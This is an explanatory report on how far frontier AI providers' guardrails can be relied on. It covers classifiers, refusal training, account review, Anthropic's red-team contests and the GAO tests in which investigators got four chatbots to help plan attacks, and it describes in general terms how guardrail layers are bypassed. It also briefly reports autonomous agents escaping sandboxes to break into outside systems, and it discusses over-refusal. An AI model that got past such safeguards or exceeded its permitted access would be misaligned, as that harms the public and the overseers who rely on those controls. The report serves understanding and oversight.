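# Public access to frontier AI: how far company guardrails can be relied on, and the case for outside oversight

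## What are provider guardrails, and who can use frontier AI?

Anyone who opens an account with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok can ask a highly capable AI model for help with a tax return, a set of symptoms or a chemistry problem, without showing a licence or giving a reason. The company that runs the model writes the rules for which requests to refuse, and for the most part it also tests those rules, enforces them and changes them when it sees fit.

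The *provider* is the company that runs an AI model and offers it to users, and it usually developed the model too. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, Anthropic of Claude, Google of Gemini, and SpaceXAI (xAI in older reports) of Grok. A *guardrail*, also called a safeguard, is any measure a provider uses to limit what users can get from its model. Some guardrails are trained into the model, so that it declines certain requests. Others are separate programs that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs, or account rules such as suspension.

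A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, defines frontier AI in the same relative way, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. According to the report, when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, leading systems could not reliably pass licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple instruction. Three years later they did both. A refusal rule that has not changed since 2022 therefore now restricts access to considerably greater capabilities.

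Deciding where to set limits on a model requires judgement about people as much as about technology. A student, a health official and someone with bad intentions might all use the same words to ask about gaps in a country's defences against epidemics. On other matters, such as whether a family should consider euthanasia for a dying relative, people disagree about what a good answer would be. Bengio and colleagues list some options for a developer in such cases: have the model decline, steer it toward the median view in some sample of people, or fit its answers to each user. The company chooses among these options, none of which is neutral.

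### The scale of public use

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on stage that day that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. The two figures may not cover the same products, because the recap refers to "our collective" users, which could include users of OpenAI's other products. The one billion active users that OpenAI announced at the end of July also included users of the programming tool Codex and a workplace product, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

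Either way, the growth is steep. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects OpenAI's public figures for ChatGPT: 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. In December 2026 OpenAI was still reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay. By a rough estimate, that would leave eleven in twelve on the free service, though the paying total includes business seats as well as personal subscriptions.

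These are OpenAI's own counts, and it is only one provider. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), though a monthly count is a looser measure than a weekly one. Many people use both products, so adding the totals counts them twice.

Use is also spreading beyond the rich countries where it began. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and schooling. Use in those countries started from a low base. Bengio and colleagues put adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. OpenAI's data exclude users under 18, the group that parents and legislators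 worry about most.

With 1.2 billion weekly users, even a tiny fraction is a lot of people. If one user in a million had a serious intent to harm, that would be 1,200 people. If one in a thousand were going through a mental health crisis, that would be 1.2 million. These fractions are hypothetical, not estimates, but at this scale a guardrail that works nearly every time can still fail often.

### Limits, protections and the control of agents

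Public discussion of AI safety conflates three problems that need different remedies. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), for instance, opens with an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no member of the public had asked them to. The same article also reports on a government test of what chatbots would tell a would-be attacker.

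One of the three is a limit on what users may obtain. The provider does not want its model to help build a weapon or write a fraudulent letter, but a user may want exactly that. Because users may try to get around such a limit, its value depends on how well it withstands deliberate attempts. A *jailbreak* is input written to make a model give what its guardrails should withhold.

Some guardrails protect the users themselves, who may be children, or ill, or in despair, and who are usually not trying to get around the guardrails. This protection depends on whether the provider's system detects the danger and keeps responding safely through a long conversation. Ordinary training can make this harder. Developers tune models on answers that people rate highly, and Bengio and colleagues describe how models tuned in this way sometimes pander to the user. Pandering about a poem does little harm,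 but it can do more when a frightened person wants to hear that a delusion is true.

The third kind of guardrail controls what an AI agent does by itself. An *agent* is a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a file system to carry out tasks under little supervision. Developers confine agents by *sandboxing*, which means cutting off the ways they can affect the outside world. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its agents had got past such restrictions more than once, and according to Engadget, the targets included a US Securities and Exchange Commission website. Containing agents is an engineering problem inside the company. The question of how far the public can rely on guardrails concerns the other two kinds, the limits and the protections, although they overlap with the third when a user directs an agent to do harm.

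### Routes of access

A provider's power to enforce either one depends on how the user reaches the model.

Most people use the consumer app, a website or phone program that the provider runs entirely. The provider holds the account and the conversation, and it writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that steer the model. It can also screen both the user's messages and the model's replies, and close the account. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, encountered these controls when they tested four chatbots in spring 2026, in the form of refusals, removal of information and account suspensions.

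An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model without going through the app. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens, or word fragments, a minute. The model still runs on computers that the provider controls or rents, so the provider can screen requests and cut a customer off. But the customer can now write the system prompt, and changing those instructions can change the same model's answers. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, tests for this. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, says in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* that his team runs a model with no system prompt, then with one, then with a negative one.

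Many people use frontier models through products that other firms have built on the provider's API. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents this as a separate line of business, in which developers and companies embed the models in what they sell. Both the provider and the firm that built the product can then set limits. The firm knows its customers and can add rules to suit them, say for a homework helper or a bank. The provider typically sees the firm's account and a stream of requests, but much less about the person using the product. Sometimes a third company is involved, as when Microsoft's Azure cloud began to offer Grok. Bengio and colleagues find that such companies share little information with one another, which makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely or most damaging.

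It is getting harder to tell where an AI app ends and an outside product begins. Canva, Figma, Zillow and Spotify have connected their services to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work*. With "Sign in with ChatGPT", which OpenAI presented in September 2026, users can also connect an OpenAI account to an app such as Notion and use their ChatGPT allowance there. A parent who has checked the settings of one app may not know which company's rules apply in another.

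Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an *open-weight* model. The developer can neither monitor its use nor recall it, so whoever runs the copy sets the limits. Cost draws customers to these models. The Korea Times reports that many businesses are now turning to cheaper, less sophisticated models, including open ones from China.

Providers can also use *staged access*, giving their strongest capabilities only to vetted users and a more limited version to the public.

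### Four steps of oversight

Companies released frontier AI to the public before most of the law governing it was in place. ChatGPT opened to everyone in November 2022 and had about 200 million weekly users by August 2024, when the European Union's AI Act entered into force. The code of practice to help developers meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models was not published until 2025.

Outside control over a provider can take four forms, each more demanding than the one before. The first is company policy alone, where the provider writes its own rules and answers to nobody else for keeping them. The most detailed policies are *frontier safety frameworks*, published documents that set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025. The company also chooses which dangers to include. In Bengio and colleagues' summary of the frameworks as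 of late 2025, the main risks are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and Cohere's framework is unusual in listing harm from ordinary, non-malicious use. The frameworks therefore deal mainly with limits on dangerous users and much less with protecting vulnerable ones.

Some providers also voluntarily invite outsiders to test their guardrails. OpenAI, for example, told ABC News that it tests its safeguards "internally and with external experts", as quoted by Tom's Guide. Unless the law requires otherwise, the provider decides who the testers are, what they may examine and how much of the results to make public.

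Government bodies can also test models without an invitation, as GAO did using only accounts. GSA can decline to approve a model for federal staff, which gives it leverage as a customer. Neither agency can order a provider to change what it offers the public. A covert test also leaves the company short of information. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, GAO withheld its methods from publication, and Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results.

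Legal duties to disclose or to undergo an audit take the choice away from the company. The EU AI Act places transparency, copyright and safety duties on providers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires companies to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents, and South Korea has passed a framework law with rules for "high-impact" systems. Disclosure records the company's own account of its conduct, while an audit compares that conduct with a standard. Under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, a company can even audit itself, so an audit provides outside oversight only if it is independent. At the start of 2026, they judged it too early to assess in detail what the new laws had achieved, and described risk management as still largely voluntary.

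The most far-reaching option would be to require government permission before release. A provider could not offer a model to the public until an agency had approved it, much as a drug company waits for a medicines regulator. Politicians sometimes sound as if they want this when they want less. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO tests, responded to them by calling for stronger safeguards before companies release their models. A law could require such safeguards without giving any official the power to block a release.

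### Four kinds of failure

Which form of oversight would help depends on what went wrong, and the documented failures fall into four kinds.

In a *deliberate bypass*, the user sets out to defeat the guardrails and succeeds. GAO's investigators did this with all four chatbots, in less than 12 hours of testing on each, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. In an interview quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh of GAO took this as evidence that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". The four trials show that a bypass was possible, but GAO accepted that they cannot show how often one would work or which product is safest.

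*Failure to protect a vulnerable user* can happen without an attacker. A child or a person in distress talks to the system in good faith, and the protection that should have changed the course of the conversation fails. Making the model harder to trick may not help this person at all.

A *limit set wrongly by the company* is a separate problem, because the guardrail may work exactly as configured. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers after someone had apparently added a line to its system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. The line was later removed. Companies can also set limits too strictly, causing the model to refuse a legitimate request, which is called an *over-refusal*.

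The last kind is a *warning not acted on*. The company receives a complaint, an alert from its own monitoring or a message from an outside researcher, and does too little or acts too late. This is a management failure, and it can make any of the others worse, as when a provider learns of a jailbreak and does not fix it. It is also the hardest kind to see from outside. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended a GAO investigator's account only after the testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat histories. The auditors could not determine whether those deletions were safety measures or errors.

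## How do guardrails work, and why do they let some things through?

A parent clearing out a cupboard might ask a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and so might someone who wants to hurt a housemate. The question passes through several guardrails before an answer appears, and others can apply hours or weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how their guardrails work together, though Anthropic withholds some details for security. Other providers may arrange theirs differently.

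### From written policy to refusal

The outermost layer of guardrails is written policy. OpenAI's usage policies forbid threats, weapons development and attempts to get around its safeguards, among much else, and its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company applies both. A policy cannot block anything by itself, but it gives staff grounds for closing an account and engineers a target for training. A company also has to write its policy without knowing what people will ask or who they will be.

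Refusal training builds part of that policy into the model by tuning it on answers that people rate highly. The model responds to the question about cleaning products based on the system prompt and the conversation so far, and it can give a partial answer instead of answering fully or declining. OpenAI, for instance, wants its models to discuss violence for historical or preventive purposes but leave out operational detail. Here, a model could name the products to keep apart and say what to do after breathing the fumes, without giving further detail.

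The model cannot check who is asking, and its training doesn't cover every situation. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so each new kind of attack requires more work. A model that refuses a request in English may also comply with it in another language. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to behave harmfully in languages with little training data, which include many languages of the Global South.

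### Screening the question and the answer

A *classifier* is a separate model that scores text and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's approach, which starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on permitted and restricted content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not content on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample questions and answers for each category. Software translates and rephrases these samples and disguises some as known kinds of attack, and the engineers train the classifier on the result.

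The question about cleaning products should pass. If a request is restricted, the system can block it before the main model answers, or redirect it. Anthropic redirects such requests from Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to Opus 5, which has less biological capability and is therefore less useful to a malicious user.

A classifier on the request runs before there is an answer, though, and a vague question can draw either a harmless summary or dangerous detail. Anthropic's system therefore also had a classifier on the answer. Language models write in tokens, and after each one this classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. Once the estimate passed a set threshold, the system cut the answer off, but it could not take back words already on the screen.

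The software around a classifier can also fail. When outsiders tested an early version of Anthropic's system, one of them seemed to have beaten it completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised a flag.

Running a large classifier on every message is expensive, so providers often screen in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's biology safeguards begin with a fast model that only checks whether the content concerns biology. A more expensive classifier then examines whatever the first model flags. At both stages, the text is the only evidence of the user's purpose.

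### Review, suspension and referral

After a user receives an answer, the company can still review the account. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan prompts, answers and uploaded files. These include classifiers, blocklists and *hash-matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. OpenAI also takes reports from users. Trained staff then examine flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They may dismiss it, find a violation or pass it on for closer investigation.

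Reviewers have the history that the earlier layers may lack. If the person who asked about cleaning products goes on to ask about a housemate's sleeping habits, and a week later about how doctors recognise poisoning, each message might pass by itself, but together they look more worrying. They could also come from a crime novelist, and OpenAI concedes that automated systems can pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent. Keeping and reading that history also reduces users' privacy.

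A provider's records cover only its own service. In Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI describes accounts whose users posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. They combined ChatGPT with other tools, including social media accounts, so the chat logs could hold only part of each scheme.

Suspending an account blocks future requests but does nothing about answers the user already has. OpenAI says it disables the account, bans the user's other accounts, tries to prevent new ones, and allows appeals. It can't stop the user from using a competitor's product or running an open-weight model on their own computer.

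As a last step, OpenAI notifies the police when staff have assessed a case against structured criteria and the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user need not have named a target, a method and a time. Under the policy it described in 2025, OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Staff deciding on a referral usually know little about the user and have to judge from text whether they are reading a plan, a fantasy or a piece of fiction.

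### Guessing age and recognising a crisis

Age prediction uses a model to estimate whether an account holder is likely to be under 18, which determines the set of protections applied to the account. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rollout on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI says the signals include the account's age, the times of day it is used, usage patterns and the user's stated age.

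If the estimate is below 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that the estimate can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved. An adult placed there by mistake can prove their age, for example with a selfie. When the system is unsure or has too little information, OpenAI applies the under-18 settings.

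That default means that more of the errors affect adults, who lose some time and perhaps some privacy correcting them. It doesn't protect a child whose account the system confidently classes as an adult's. None of the signals proves a user's age. A teenager might give a false age and be active at the same hours as adults, and several family members might share one account.

Crisis responses depend on the content of the conversation more than on the account. OpenAI worked with mental health experts to train its model to recognise distress, calm the exchange and point people towards professional help. The product can also show crisis hotlines, move a sensitive conversation to a safer model and suggest a break during a long session. For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI may notify a parent if its systems and reviewers both detect signs of acute distress.

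All of this depends on some sign of distress in the text. Someone who hides their distress or jokes about it may leave very little for the system to detect. If ChatGPT does show a helpline number, it can't reliably tell whether the person called.

### The same words from different people

Most of these layers classify text, but the danger depends partly on who wrote it and what that person will do next. Better analysis of the question about cleaning products won't distinguish the parent from the person who wants to hurt a housemate.

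A constitution avoids part of the problem by restricting answers according to their subject and level of detail. Very few people have an innocent reason to ask a chatbot how to scale up production of a restricted chemical, so a rule against answering blocks few legitimate requests. This works less well for the many questions in medicine, chemistry and security where a professional and an attacker want similar information. Users can explain why they are asking, but if the system accepts their explanations, attackers will give false ones, and if it ignores them, it will turn away some nurses and safety inspectors.

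The provider therefore has to choose how many errors of each kind to accept. A classifier produces a score, and the provider sets the threshold for blocking. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first fixed how many wrong flags they would tolerate on samples of ordinary conversation, then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Their earlier prototype, which put resistance to attack first, refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, and few people would pay for a product that refused so much.

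### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). The company warned that harmful content it would normally block might get through in long conversations.

Guardrails probably let some things through partly because of how language models produce text. A model computes each reply from the text that precedes it. At the start, that text is mostly the provider's instructions and one question. Two hundred messages later, it is mostly the conversation, including the model's own replies, which make the next reply more likely to share the same tone and assumptions. If the model has gone along with a false belief for an hour, it will most likely do so again. The tendency to pander to users adds to this.

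Screening also has trouble with gradual change. OpenAI gives the example of a message that seems harmless alone but belongs to a worrying pattern within a conversation or across several. A classifier that scores a single message has no other messages to compare it with. One that scores the whole conversation costs more to run, and its developers have to train and test it on long examples. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cut the test conversations off at 20,000 tokens, much less than someone can write to a chatbot in a month.

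OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries, which carry relevant context over from earlier chats. They apply to conversations about self-harm and harm to others, and the company may try something similar for biology and cyber security. It still says that risk which only emerges over time is difficult to recognise.

### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

Most providers publish little about how well their screening works. Anthropic has published more than most on one narrow part of it, the classifiers that guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

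Sharma and colleagues began with a contest, inviting 405 people to attack the prototype and offering up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. The 183 who took an active part together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so the result showed that strong protection was possible at a refusal rate no provider would accept.

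Anthropic then built a practical version and tested it on software-generated attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to computing costs.

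These are good results against fixed kinds of attack, but people adapt their attacks. When Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025, 339 people took part and nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people then passed them all, one using a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers because an automatic grader told them whether they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

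Later testing exposed a weakness in the design. One classifier checked the question and another checked the answer, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. Such disguises also made the model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32 per cent. The gap between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

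They replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the question. This cut the rate of serious failures by about half but required 50 per cent more computation. To reduce the computation, they added a much simpler first check, known as a *linear probe*. A model produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations, as it writes, and the probe adds these up with fixed weights to score likely harm. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

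Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
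| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is lower computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1 per cent for the final system, measured on traffic to an earlier model, compared with 23.7 per cent before.

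In the comparison that Cunningham and colleagues ran themselves, refusals fell by just under a third, from 0.073 per cent of queries with the first generation to 0.05 per cent. Anthropic announced a fall of 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 per cent came from an earlier set-up with other rules and a small sample. Anthropic also presents the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get dangerous information. The researchers measured the 0.05 per cent over a month in a *shadow deployment*, a trial in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the scores.

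Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four, but a single finding is too few for a reliable comparison. At the first generation's rate, they would have found between three and four. By a rough calculation that treats the attempts as independent, a system no better than the first generation would still have shown one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Testers also spent some 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is further evidence of improvement. Specialists outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks in the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

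None of these figures covers fraud, stalking, self-harm or children's safety. Anthropic trained the classifiers on rules about weapons, where experts can write down fairly exactly what is off limits. Nobody has shown that experts can write equally precise rules for a conversation with a lonely teenager.

### Rare dangers, many users

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean half a million refusals across a billion exchanges, and the published results do not show how many of those would be justified.

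Suppose 1,000 of 1 billion conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 990 dangerous conversations and misses 10. It also flags about 1 million harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If engineers reduce the rate of wrong flags to 0.01 per cent, the classifier flags about 100,000 harmless conversations and about one flag in a hundred is correct, but it still misses 10 dangerous conversations.

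If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, the first version would keep about 40 people busy full time for a year, and the improved one about four. The high share of false flags also limits what a provider can reasonably do based on a flag alone. Sending a request to a weaker model is a small imposition on an innocent user. Closing the account is a larger one, and calling the police would be indefensible when 99 flags in 100 are wrong. This is a good reason to have a person review automatic flags before the provider imposes heavier penalties, as OpenAI does.

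### Layers and persistence

Providers use several layers of guardrails because each one misses some harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. The layers give less protection together if they tend to fail on the same requests.

If three hypothetical layers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, each layer lets through a tenth of what reaches it, so 0.1 per cent gets through all three. But if requests that fool the first layer tend to fool the others, the second might miss half of what reaches it and the third 80 per cent. Then 4 per cent would get through, forty times as much.

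Real layers probably fall somewhere between the two. Classifiers from the same company often share training data, and an attacker who knows about all the layers will look for something that gets past all of them at once. Sharma and colleagues tested their layers on a sample of questions from their contest. With refusal training alone, about 14 per cent of attacks succeeded. Adding a classifier on the request cut this to 2 per cent, and adding another on the answer cut it to 0.5 per cent, so the final layer still missed a quarter of the attacks that reached it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores overlapped with each other. Combining the probe with one of these classifiers worked better than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes far less computation.

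Repeated attempts make all of these guardrails more likely to fail. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will work. Risk also accumulates for a vulnerable person who is not trying to get past the guardrails. By the same calculation, if a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, a conversation of 200 turns has about an 18 per cent chance of containing one. These rates are invented, and real attempts are seldom independent, since people learn from their failures and a method that fails once may keep failing.

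A provider can make it harder to keep trying to get past its guardrails by monitoring for repeated attempts. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a gap. This works best when the attempts come from one account, and it helps less once someone has shared a working method, because the next person may need only one try.

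Guardrails work somewhat better against complicated projects. Sharma and colleagues model a technical process as a chain of steps. Based on their most successful attacker's results, they assume a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Someone who needed ten detailed answers would then get all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time. The researchers treat the steps as independent and equally hard, but a patient attacker can retry the ones that failed.

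How well these measures work therefore depends heavily on who is using the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models while they are in use. Fifteen of them rest on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari considers them workable only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. The ratings are largely one author's judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in refusals, leaving only the restrictions that the platform hosting it chooses to enforce.

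## Can a determined user get past the guardrails?

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes how all four chatbots gave the investigators information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. The four companies objected to the tests. Several of their objections are sound, and GAO accepted some of them, but no company has shown that the bypasses did not happen.

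### How GAO ran the tests

The audit lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick the four most used platforms as of April 2026. With help from experts, it chose two attack scenarios, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D so that readers cannot tell which company's product gave which answers.

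The investigators assigned scenarios to platforms at random, so they could not pair a platform they expected to fail with the easier scenario. The platforms still aren't comparable, because each was tested on only one of the two scenarios and, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), only once.

The companies did not know they were being tested. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), the investigators posed as ordinary users, but they may have had more than an ordinary user's skills. GAO describes the bypass methods as common, so the investigators do not seem to have needed a secret technique or access to the models' inner workings. But it warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a complete beginner might have taken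 much longer or given up.

The investigators checked what the chatbots had told them by doing their own research, visiting sites and interviewing specialists. For safety, they changed some steps and left others untested. GAO calls the resulting plans "largely viable", meaning that the information was good enough to plan and carry out an attack. GAO acknowledges that the success of a real attack would also depend on many other factors, including the attacker's competence and luck.

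### What the chatbots gave away

Guardrails activated on all four platforms, and the chatbots refused some requests. Scripps News reports that both platforms in the mass-casualty scenario first refused the investigators, then later gave them what they wanted. GAO got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. That is an upper limit for the whole exercise, so some platforms may have taken far less time to bypass.

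The answers were specific, though one of the four platforms gave nothing on timing. They also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK mentions inaccurate maps, physical obstacles missing from a plan, and a proposed date that did not match the intended event. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cyber security, told Cybernews that the two platforms in the mass-casualty scenario were "free of hallucinations" (invented facts). Yet only those two proposed an exact date, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, which a specialist reviewed for GAO and judged workable.

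Mistakes like these would matter less to someone who checks the answers, as GAO did, than to someone who trusts them. The guardrails still failed, because they were meant to withhold the information whether or not it was right. A wrong map reflects a gap in the model's knowledge, and later models will probably make such mistakes less often.

It is less clear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated these, and asked it to clarify where the details had come from. GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. That is enough to show that the guardrails failed, but the public can't tell how much of the work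 the chatbot did, because the details are withheld for safety.

### One bad answer in a hundred

One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and sorted its model's responses. Walsh told FedScoop that about a third were benign answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. He said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but added that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

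FedScoop does not name the company, but the number is close to the 325 responses that OpenAI says it reviewed. OpenAI judged that three responses fell short of its policies. If those three are among the 325, just under 1 per cent of ChatGPT's responses fell short. By that measure the guardrails worked about 99 per cent of the time, even though they failed to stop the one user who was trying to get past them.

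Both figures can be right, because even a small chance of failure at each response adds up when the user can keep asking.

The company's three groups account for practically all the answers, so either harmful answers were very rare or the company counted as "benign" some answers that contributed to a harmful plan. OpenAI has said that messages can look harmless individually but worrying together, and a count of single responses would miss this.

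### What happened to the accounts

IBTimes UK reported that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, and that two others removed parts of the chat histories. If the suspension was a response to the investigator's requests, it is a modest point in the companies' favour, because it would suggest that monitoring had detected the pattern even though the model had failed to refuse. With a real attacker, a late suspension might at least alert staff, who could then decide whether to call the police.

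Removing text from a chat history achieves less, because anyone planning an attack could already have copied the answer or photographed the screen. Deletion may also have a drawback, since a user, a parent or an investigator can no longer show the passage to anyone, although the company may keep its own copy. If the auditors could not tell a safety measure from a fault after months of work and interviews with company officials, an ordinary customer has little hope of doing so.

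### Which objections hold

Anthropic made the most detailed criticisms of the method. It said the tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed with all three points.

One successful bypass in one test is very weak evidence of how often a given platform would fail. Even a platform that stopped 19 investigators in 20 would fail a single test 5 per cent of the time. The four results together are slightly stronger evidence. If investigators like GAO's had only an even chance of succeeding on each platform, they would have succeeded on all four about one time in 16. So the bypass rate for people with their skills and persistence was probably not low, though this calculation treats the four tests as alike and independent, which they weren't. GAO's four bypasses do refute the claim that the guardrails reliably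 stop a determined user, since one clear counterexample is enough to do that.

Readers also cannot use GAO's results to choose a safer chatbot. A platform whose guardrails failed in the economic scenario might have resisted in the other one, or the reverse. The findings do not show which company did worst, or support any company's suggestion that it did better than its rivals.

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline group attempting the same task without AI. Without one, GAO could not measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the AI than with other available means. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its work.

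That reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's web page for *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, which states that the information was not new but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the hours but only estimated the weeks or months, since it did not time anyone doing the same job with a search engine and a library. The comparison may well be right, but it deserves less weight than the finding that the guardrails failed.

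SpaceXAI told GAO that it moderates some accounts more strictly than others, and that the paid US accounts used in the tests carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. Grok's guardrails might therefore have been harder to bypass from a free account, which would make GAO's result a poor guide to what most users would encounter. But anyone in the country with a bank card can open a paid account, including someone planning an attack there, so if paid accounts get lighter screening, a determined person can easily get it too.

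Google pointed to a policy that forbids users from generating content that would enable dangerous activities, and said it expects them to follow it. Such a rule will not deter someone prepared to commit a far more serious offence than breaking the terms of service.

### The reply that the models were old

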